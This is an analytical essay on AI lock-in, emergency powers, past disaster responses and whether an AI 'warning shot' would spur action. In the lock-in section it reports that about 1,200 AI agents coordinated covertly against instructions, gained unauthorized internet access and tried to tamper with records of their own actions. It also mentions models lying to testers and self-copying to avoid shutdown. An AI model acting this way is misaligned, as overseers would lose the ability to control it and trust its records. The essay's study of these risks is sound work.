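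MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. In other words, he thinks events this century could determine a substantial part of how well the future goes. He offers the figure as his own view, without calculating it.

### Why lock-in might fail

The scheme requires AI systems that reliably keep their goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. Chan and colleagues describe how, before the Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, although they were supposed to be working separately. They also gained unauthorized internet access and tried to tamper with records of their own actions. A dictator could not rely on a police force that behaved like this. Identical systems also share the same flaws, so one successful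 hack might disable the whole force. These weaknesses offer limited comfort, because AI systems that escaped the dictator's control might keep power for themselves.

A perfectly preserved AGI would still face questions its designers had not settled. MacAskill compares consulting the AGI's original copy to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But by 1791 the two men disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank.

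Rivals may also remain. Chan and colleagues note that AI capabilities could spread quickly enough to preserve some checks on power. If foreign rivals alone kept the yearly chance of reversal at 0.1 percent, the regime's half-life could not exceed about 690 years, however tight its control at home. Rulers' values could change too, and MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might later give up power. He thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments.

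People have often been wrong about what would last. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, and it lasted twelve years. Few experts foresaw the collapse of the Soviet Union. Holden Karnofsky, in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, names lock-in as a weak point of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*.

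MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future. A roulette ball, for example, moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Past rulers failed partly because they died, could not choose their successors' values and could not foresee new technology, and AI might remove all these limits. The historical record is strong evidence against lock-in by regimes with these limits, but weaker evidence about regimes without them. Whether a regime without them is possible is still a theoretical question.

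### The timing argument

Choices about AI made during a ten-year emergency could outlast it, even if the emergency ends on schedule. Suppose in the sixth year after the grid attack, the government decides that its new military AI will take orders from the prime minister alone. In the tenth year the emergency laws expire, but the military AI still obeys the same person.

For the emergency to have this effect, the decisive choices have to fall within the ten years, the emergency has to make them worse, and they have to last. Forecasts of AI progress are mainly relevant to the first condition. In August 2025 MacAskill cited estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus of a 77 percent chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant within each period, there is about a 50 percent chance that AGI would arrive during an emergency that began in 2025,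 and about a 14 percent chance that it would arrive during one that began in 2045 if it had not been built by then.

Evidence from 2026 suggests AGI could come sooner. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Some tentative extrapolations imply AI will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

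Progress could then speed up sharply. Economists measure the "returns to research effort", *r*, to see whether better AI researchers would improve AI fast enough to make up for new discoveries getting harder. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. A ten-year emergency at that speed would include a century of AI progress at today's pace.

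MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar argument about technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so governments would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as those about new weapons, the treatment of digital minds and claims to resources in space. An emergency government might make most of them.

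The acceleration is far from certain. Shortages of computing power or data, long training runs, and tasks that are hard to automate could all slow research. Even superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because physical experiments and new supply chains take time. A country could also build AGI and leave the most important decisions about its use open.

To see how much the forecasts matter, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the emergency makes the decisive choices worse and a 20 percent chance that bad choices then last. If there is a 50 percent chance that the choices fall within the ten-year emergency, the chance of lasting harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2 percent. This is close to the 2.3 percent at which a disaster that might destroy half the future's value would be about as serious as the superforecasters' extinction risk. If the chance that the choices fall within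 the emergency is 14 percent, the result is about 0.6 percent, and if it is 100 percent, the result is 4 percent. Shorter forecasts strengthen the argument, but no forecast can establish whether bad choices would last.

### Permanence through too weak a response

Governments could also make a bad outcome permanent by doing too little. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments that came to see AI as an unacceptable danger could still restrain it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to developing more advanced AI. His plan would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips, and restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build. States would inspect one another to check compliance.

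The plan focuses on training because training is much easier to control than the use of trained models. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversal | Ways to lose the option |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models longer; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can operate without humans |
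| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement |

A ban on large training runs might not work for long, because better algorithms let smaller runs reach the same capability. Estimates of algorithmic progress imply that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If the trend continued, one chip could train an equally capable model in the same time after about ten and a half years at the slow rate, or a little under three at the fast one.

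Deleting a dangerous model may not solve the problem, because copies could remain. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training creates many copies. Governments do not yet have a way to prove to rivals that they have deleted every copy.

Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should act early. He recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor their use, requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. These steps would not halt AI development now. But the same reasoning supports acting early at almost any time, even when the danger is still small. The full plan would also give governments considerable power over research, possibly including regular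 interviews with scientists.

Overreacting in one area can weaken the response in another. Barnett notes that war between the United States and China would make it nearly impossible for them to agree on restraint. If the victims of the grid attack retaliated against the wrong country, they could destroy the cooperation needed to prevent a worse disaster. A smaller dispute could do similar damage if countries stopped trusting each other and ended inspections.

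### Weighing the two errors

Past evidence suggests that too weak a response is harder to undo than one that is too strong. Autocracies have collapsed at rates of a few percent a year or more, but nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. However, repression harms people from the start, while losing the ability to restrain AI does great harm only if restraint turns out to be necessary. AI could also make repressive governments last much longer than past ones. Needless restrictions could also delay medical cures and other benefits.

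Whether it is better to impose controls on AI now or wait depends on numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments will later need to restrain AI, a 20 percent chance that waiting makes this impossible, and a loss of half the future's value if both happen. The expected loss from waiting is then 1 percent of the future's value. If acting now has a 5 percent chance of creating lasting repression that costs 20 percent of the future's value, the expected loss from acting is also 1 percent. Doubt that AI will become dangerous favors waiting, while trust in the country's courts and elections favors acting now because it makes lasting repression seem less likely.

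Expiry dates help keep emergency powers from becoming permanent, but they can also let safeguards against dangerous AI lapse. If a data-center monitoring law lapses for a year because parliament is deadlocked, a company could train and release a dangerous model during that year, and renewing the law would not undo the release. A government could instead have censorship and home searches end unless parliament votes to continue them, but let monitoring of the largest data centers continue until parliament votes to end it.

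## What societies have learned from past disasters

After a disaster, a parliament decides which emergency measures to keep based partly on what its members think the disaster taught them, and they can be sincere but mistaken. A lesson can be judged by whether it is right about the disaster's cause, whether it also protects against the most important related dangers, and whether the remedy does less harm than it prevents.

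After hijackers forced their way into cockpits on September 11, 2001, airlines addressed that weakness by fitting reinforced cockpit doors. Mark Stewart and John Mueller estimated in 2008 that the doors cost about $800,000 for each life they saved, compared with $180 million for armed marshals on flights. But the doors also made it harder to stop a pilot who wanted to crash the plane. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used one to lock out his captain, then flew into a mountain and killed all 150 people on board.

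### Why rare disasters are hard to learn from

People usually learn by trying something many times, but large disasters seldom repeat. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations turn such events into an accepted history. Members have to agree on what happened before they can act together, but the account they agree on may be wrong. One event is also weak evidence of how soon to expect another. If a country has had one meltdown in 30 years, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one every 5 years to one every 1,200 years.

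People often interpret a new situation through a vivid analogy. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn too much from dramatic events they lived through, and remember what happened better than why. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong tested this on the American decision to fight in Vietnam. President Johnson's advisers kept comparing Vietnam to Korea, where the United States had saved the South but had drawn China into the war. The comparison made the war in Vietnam look necessary and winnable, as long as the United States escalated gradually enough to keep China out. George Ball, a senior diplomat, thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide, but few of his colleagues agreed.

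The public can also respond to an event by opposing a technology only loosely related to it. Opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) links this to mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which had much to do with modified crops.

Near misses could supply some of the experience that societies lack, but people tend to count them as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Both groups rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options, because the situation felt safer to them even when they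 had not lowered their estimate of the odds.

In 1986 NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger after flying repeatedly with seals it knew were faulty. It repeated the mistake with foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank. This had happened on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam the size of a suitcase damaged the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven crew members died. The Daily Texan's *Researchers study shuttle explosions to explain why organizations repeat mistakes* (2016) describes later research on why organizations repeat errors this large.

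*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) argues that near misses can make people more cautious or less. According to an article on PreventionWeb, the effect depends on whether people see the near miss as a disaster that almost happened or as a system that held up.

Interests and timing also matter. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that advocates prepare their favorite policies and wait for a problem to attach them to. A disaster opens a "policy window", which soon closes. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, found that such events change policy mainly where an organized group is ready to use them. The US Congress had argued about oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The following year it passed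 a liability law that also phased in double hulls for tankers. A policy prepared before a disaster can still be the right one, but its supporters would probably have proposed it whatever the investigation found.

Even a correct lesson may be too narrow. Beckstead, writing for GiveWell, noted that people often cite the 1918 influenza when arguing for better defenses against disease, but that it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He thought the harm of a catastrophe would far outweigh the benefit of being readier for one type of danger. Lessons can be too narrow even within one type of danger. Britain had a detailed plan for pandemic influenza, and in 2024 its official COVID-19 inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

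### Nuclear power after three accidents

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the reactor was running at low power and the operators caught the problem, but nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

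The radiation released in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did too little harm to measure, according to AI Impacts. The nuclear industry set up its own inspection body within a year, and plants improved their control rooms and training. These changes addressed the cause of the accident at modest cost. Utilities had already canceled many reactor orders before the accident because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, though the accident is famous for ending the construction of American reactors.

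Chernobyl, in 1986, was far worse. About 30 people died within three months, and the WHO has estimated about 9,000 later cancer deaths, a figure that others dispute. Soviet officials said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish plant detected the fallout. Governments responded with two treaties, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance, and both dealt with real failures. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum. That is harder to defend on the cause test, because Western reactors did not have the Soviet reactor's design flaw, which could make its power surge as cooling water boiled away.

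Fear of fallout from Chernobyl had political effects far from the accident. Mehic (2023), in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents*, found that Swedish voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Greens, after allowing for their earlier views on nuclear power. Opposition to it grew mainly among people who followed local media closely.

Competitors of nuclear power also stood to gain from the lesson of Chernobyl. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that donations from American fossil fuel groups to congressional candidates rose after the accident and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. Worldwide, the growth of nuclear power slowed most in democracies. According to an earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*,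 delays in building new plants kept older, less safe ones running longer, so the response to Chernobyl may have partly undermined the safety it was meant to improve.

Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports the economists' estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants and that the resulting air pollution took more than 318 million years of life in democracies. These figures are much less certain than the voting data because they assume that the earlier pace of construction would have continued for 38 years. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so construction there would have ended around the time of Chernobyl anyway, although Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) also attributes its end to the accident.

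#### Higher prices and colder homes in Japan

In March 2011 a tsunami roughly 14 meters high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, disabled its backup generators and caused three meltdowns. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood on higher ground and shut down safely. The main technical lesson was therefore to protect reactors and their emergency power from floods. A parliamentary commission also blamed collusion between the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators. Japan created a new regulator in 2012 and later imposed stricter safety standards. But all of the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012, including those at little risk from a tsunami.

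Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, estimated how many people died because Japan's nuclear shutdown after the 2011 Fukushima accident made electricity more expensive. Power companies replaced nuclear power with imported fossil fuels. Before the accident, the nuclear share of electricity ranged from zero in Okinawa to 44 percent in Hokkaido and Kansai, so price increases varied widely by region. Between January 2011 and December 2014, prices rose by 38 percent in Tokyo and 14 percent in Okinawa.

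Neidell and colleagues used these differences in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that a 10 percent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 percent, after a two-month delay. They also found that cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive, after allowing for each city's usual seasonal pattern and for nationwide changes. This happened only when the temperature was below freezing, and the extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease. They found no such effect for summer heat.

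"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle: Evidence from Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident" calculates that higher electricity prices after the accident caused 1,280 deaths in four years in the Japanese cities it studied, or over 4,500 if the rest of Japan responded in the same way. By comparison, it cites a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation.

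The national figure is the weaker one because it depends on how well a few cold cities represent the rest of the country. Sapporo, the Hokkaido city in the sample, has about 2,000 hours below freezing a year, while Tokyo has about 40. The calculation also attributes the whole price rise to the shutdown, although oil prices were high for other reasons. The main finding held when Neidell and colleagues left out the northern regions, where many homes burn kerosene or gas.

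The benefit of the shutdown was any future accident it prevented, so comparing these deaths with the accident's own toll does not settle whether it was worthwhile. On the national estimate, the shutdown killed about 1,125 people a year. To save lives on balance, it would have had to prevent about five accidents as deadly as Fukushima every six years. On the lower estimate, it would have had to prevent about one every four years. Either rate is implausible, though the calculation does not count the roughly 160,000 people who had to leave their homes. A short shutdown for inspections could still have been worthwhile.

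#### Replacement coal in Germany

Germany agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives shortly before the Fukushima accident. After the accident, it restored the earlier deadline of 2022 and immediately closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors, even though Germany faces no comparable tsunami risk. In Kingdon's terms, the accident opened a policy window for a plan that already existed.

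Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, weather and fuel prices. It predicted how much electricity each plant would have produced through 2017 with and without the reactor closures. Nuclear output fell by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Power from hard coal rose by 28.5 terawatt-hours, and imports and gas replaced much of the rest. The economists then used studies of air pollution to estimate that the extra emissions caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. They estimated the total cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from those deaths.

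The journal version, published in 2022, lowered the estimated cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worth its cost. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint, attributes 5,800 deaths in total to the phase-out, equivalent to just over five years at 1,100 deaths a year.

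The estimated death toll of Germany's nuclear phase-out depends on what the country would have done had it kept its reactors running. After deciding to close them, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30 to 35 percent, so the phase-out itself may have caused part of the growth in wind and solar power. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that, even allowing for this, coal and imports replaced most of the lost power. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, told Grist for *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that everyone already knew coal was more harmful than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear power the world should have in the long run. This is a fair criticism of the study's scope, but it does not lower the estimate of deaths.

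In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out of nuclear power. People can see an evacuated town, but a death from coal smoke looks like any other death from heart or lung disease. The decision fails the coverage test because it reduced one danger of producing electricity and increased another.

#### Reversing the lesson

Japan has partly returned to nuclear power since the Fukushima accident. Fifteen reactors are running again, out of 54 before the accident, according to Shanahan's *Japan switched one reactor back on at the biggest nuclear station*. Nuclear power supplied 9 percent of the country's electricity in 2024, down from about 30 percent. In February 2026 TEPCO restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. It had added watertight doors and backup generators, but 60 percent of people living within 30 kilometers opposed the restart,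 according to Večernji list's *Japan ponovno na nuklearni pogon, hoće li i Njemačka tim putem*. In November a construction problem delayed the second reactor, according to Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026). Japan still has no viable plan for permanently storing its nuclear waste, according to the Associated Press' *Reactor reboot at world’s largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026).

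The United States is lending up to $4.4 billion to reopen three closed nuclear plants, including one at Three Mile Island. These plants shut mainly because their electricity was too expensive, according to nuclear-news' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), so their reopening is little evidence of whether safety fears have changed. But Japan's restarts are evidence that a country can undo an excessive response, even if it takes 15 years and comes too late for the people who died in the meantime.

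### What governments built after COVID-19

Some countries had learned from outbreaks that came before COVID-19. In 2015 one traveler brought the respiratory disease MERS to South Korea, where it infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases. The lesson was specific, and it applied to COVID-19 because the two diseases happened to be similar.

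After COVID-19, governments did more to prepare for pandemics than they had before. The World Bank opened a fund for pandemic preparedness in 2022. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. They left its most disputed part, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later negotiation. Stronger international health regulations took effect that September, with a new alert level for pandemics. Health agencies also kept some inexpensive new tools, such as testing sewage for viruses.

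The largest plans mostly failed. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning, but Congress funded only a small part. The United States rejected the new health regulations in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. It also canceled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines using messenger RNA, the technology that had produced a COVID-19 vaccine in under a year. Some state legislatures drew a lesson from the government response to the pandemic and cut their governors' emergency powers.

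Disagreement about the pandemic's cause explains part of this. The remedy is to regulate markets and farms if the virus came from the wildlife trade, or to restrict dangerous research if it escaped from a laboratory. Governments could have done both without knowing which explanation was right. AI Impacts had recorded no significant policy change on dangerous research by the end of 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for the most dangerous experiments until his officials had written new rules.

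Other remedies work against nearly any respiratory disease. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would help against influenza, a new coronavirus or an engineered virus. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American society of ventilation engineers, published a standard for reducing airborne infection in buildings, but it is voluntary unless local building codes adopt it.

Cost is a weak reason for doing so little to prepare for pandemics. In 2022 the World Bank and the WHO estimated that adequate preparation would cost about $31 billion a year worldwide. The International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy more than $12 trillion by 2024. Even if such a pandemic came only once a century, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented about a quarter of the economic loss, not counting lives saved. But governments would have to spend the money every year, and the benefit might come only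 after they had left office.

### Disasters followed by lasting improvement

#### Drug safety

In 1937 an American company dissolved the new antibacterial drug sulfanilamide in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing it for safety. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No federal law required safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", a word reserved for medicines containing alcohol.

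A bill to strengthen US drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed a version that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling any new drug. A ban on the toxic solvent alone would have prevented a repeat of the poisoning, but the wider rule also covered the sedative thalidomide, which a company applied to sell in 1960. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 law to keep asking for better safety data. Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but only about 17 in the United States, where the company had distributed samples.

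The reform that followed in 1962 was less suited to the disaster that prompted it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and marketing since 1959, and the thalidomide scandal revived his bill. Its main new rule required companies to prove that a drug worked, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year fell by more than half after the law passed, and he thought it did more harm than good. Others replied that the number was already falling before the law and also fell in other countries. Most countries now require similar proof, but the older lesson about testing medicines for safety is still not applied everywhere. In 2022 about 70 children in the Gambia died after taking cough syrups that investigators linked to diethylene glycol and a related poison.

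#### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood a landing instruction and flew into a hill in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. In 1976 the aviation regulator and NASA started a national system for confidential safety reports. NASA runs it, so pilots can admit mistakes without giving their names to the agency that might punish them.

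Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation, whose decisions the board often had to criticize. The board investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot issue fines. According to a chapter from the National Academies, industries with few accidents study each one in great detail and look for warning signs in near accidents. Most flight safety investigators work for airlines, where they review reports of minor incidents and never visit a crash site, according to *The invisible work of risk management* in Risk and Regulation.

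These practices have helped make flying very safe, though better engines and navigation also contributed. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) asked whether airlines could keep improving now that accidents are so rare. According to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), they found that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

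In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia caused the plane's software to keep pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew recover. The next day the same aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. Regulators let the model keep flying, and five months later another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157.

#### The United Nations

The founders of the United Nations could learn from the failure of the League of Nations. The United States had never joined the League, and almost any member of its council could block action. The UN Charter of 1945 gave a veto to only five powers and allowed the Security Council to order the use of force. The US Senate, which had rejected the League, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

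There has been no third world war, but nuclear weapons, military alliances and European integration may explain this better than the UN Charter does. Peacekeeping, which the Charter does not mention, is better evidence of the UN's success. The political scientist Virginia Page Fortna found in 2008 that peacekeepers cut the risk of renewed fighting after civil wars by more than half. The veto kept the great powers in the UN but left it unable to restrain them. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its invasion of Ukraine.

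#### The Black Death

Survivors of the Black Death benefited because workers were scarce, though rulers tried to prevent those gains. In 1351 England's parliament tried to hold wages at their level before the plague, but it failed, and real wages roughly doubled over the next century. But Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf found that English women on yearly contracts gained little. In much of eastern Europe, where lords were stronger, serfdom became harsher in the following centuries.

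Societies learned one good lesson from the plague because it kept coming back. In 1377 the port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travelers from infected places wait 30 days before entering. Nobody knew that bacteria caused the disease, but people there had noticed that it arrived with travelers and goods. A remedy can therefore work even when people understand only part of the cause.

The worst lesson people drew from the Black Death was the false belief that Jews had caused it by poisoning wells. In many German towns, people acted on this belief by murdering Jews. In 2012, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared these towns with others that had Jewish communities but no such massacres. In the 1920s, nearly six centuries after the plague, attacks on Jews were more common in the towns with a history of massacres, and the Nazi Party did better there in 1928. The link was weaker or absent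 in cities with long-distance trade or fast growth. This is some of the strongest evidence that the harm done by a society's response to a disaster can last for centuries, though the massacres may partly reflect hatred that predated the plague.

### What the successes have in common

Four conditions seem to help people draw a good lesson: repeated events, a clear cause, independent investigators and an available remedy.

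| Case | Repeated events | Clear cause | Independent investigators | Available remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1938 | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes, a bill from 1933 |
| Aviation | Many | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| United Nations | Two world wars | Disputed | No | Partly, by reforming the League |
| Japan after Fukushima | Few, and all different | Yes | Yes | Yes, flood protection |
| Pandemics after COVID-19 | Several | Disputed | Limited access | Yes, but expensive |

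Of the conditions that help societies learn from disasters, repetition may be the easiest to do without. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and aircraft measurements soon tied it to chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They had only this one case to learn from, but the measurements were clear and manufacturers could develop substitutes.

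Japan met three of the conditions after Fukushima and still kept safe reactors closed for years. Investigators can establish why a plant flooded, but voters and politicians decide how much safety is worth, and they may not notice the harm the remedy does. An independent body that also counted this harm might have helped, since economists published estimates of it for Japan and Germany only years after the closures.

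The list of conditions comes from a few well-known cases, most of which people remember because they ended well. A fairer test would start with every large disaster of a given type, including those that changed nothing.

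## What an AI disaster would teach

Societies have little practice at learning from AI disasters because few have happened. The companies involved also hold most of the evidence, and people disagree about the remedy. Many who worry about AI still hope that a warning shot will make governments act, while others think this hope is misplaced. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 provides some evidence about who is right.

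### Would a warning shot work?

The case for warning shots is mainly political. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that a conspicuous failure can turn an abstract fear into a reasonable concern, making politicians willing to discuss pauses or mandatory oversight. When an incident makes the news, people who were privately worried also learn that others are worried too. The sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937 similarly built support for a drug bill that had been stuck in Congress for years. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a burst of policymaking without a disaster, though little of it lasted.

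Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, considers it callous to hope for a disaster and doubts that one would help. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or lost interest. Elmore concludes that an event warns only people who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the same slow work of persuasion whether or not a disaster is coming. Some readers replied that they could do this and also prepare for moments when politicians are unusually attentive. Elmore agreed, so the dispute is partly about emphasis.

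*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not hear the same warning.

Early alarms can also make later ones easier to ignore. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that one of the company's AI systems was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak. When the technology improves, the same alarm sounds like an old mistake. For example, people used to say the world would be alarmed if AI models lied to the researchers testing them, but models have already done so without causing that reaction.

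Even after a striking discovery, skeptics might still think an existential catastrophe very unlikely. In a study involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, skeptics said their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

Another writer on AI risk argued in August 2026 that people can be persuaded without a disaster. Concern had grown for more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. Politicians could usually wait for other kinds of disaster to happen before acting, because their own lives were not at stake. But a single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understand this should treat the risk as seriously as a possible war. The closest precedent the writer gave was nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognized before anyone had detonated one.

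That precedent is less encouraging than it seems, because convincing leaders that a technology is extremely powerful can make them want to get it before others do. The United States responded to the discovery by building the bomb, and the Baruch Plan for international control failed.

### Eight criteria for success

In 2026, researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The table summarizes how they judged several kinds of event against the first seven. They left out the eighth because it depends mostly on what advocates have prepared.

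| Criterion | Pandemic made with AI | Military uses of AI | Cyberattack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: the event is plausible | Yes | Yes, some have happened | Yes |
| Timely: people can still prevent something worse | Uncertain | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral: it makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes for armed robots, less for secret systems | Yes |
| Sudden: it happens over a short time | Yes | Doubtful | Uncertain |
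| Unexpected: it changes what people believe | Yes | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it | Doubtful | Uncertain | Probably |
| Backlash: people turn against AI development | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response available: a good policy is ready | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |

A pandemic would frighten everyone, but scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and it would be even harder to show that AI had helped someone design a virus. AI would probably also help develop vaccines, which would give people a reason to want more AI.

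Military uses tend to arrive gradually. Police and soldiers have already dropped tear gas from drones without causing lasting outrage. Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, so people who see them in action may want their own army to have them.

The researchers compare two earlier cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession took much notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, which then shut its pipeline. The attack damaged no equipment, but drivers ran short of gasoline and the White House got involved. Public reaction therefore seems to depend more on disruption to daily life than on the attackers' technical skill. Even so, the researchers expect most of the anger after an AI cyberattack to turn into demand for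 AI defenses. They conclude that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response.

If an incident had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, independently of the others, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. Among five such incidents, the chance that at least one met all eight would be 60 percent, or 29 percent if the Lemoine effect halved the chance of success after each failure. These figures are probably somewhat too low because the criteria are not independent. An event that shocks people, for example, is usually sudden too. Advocates have the most influence over the eighth criterion, that a good policy is ready. Doubling the chance of meeting that one would double the chance of meeting all eight.

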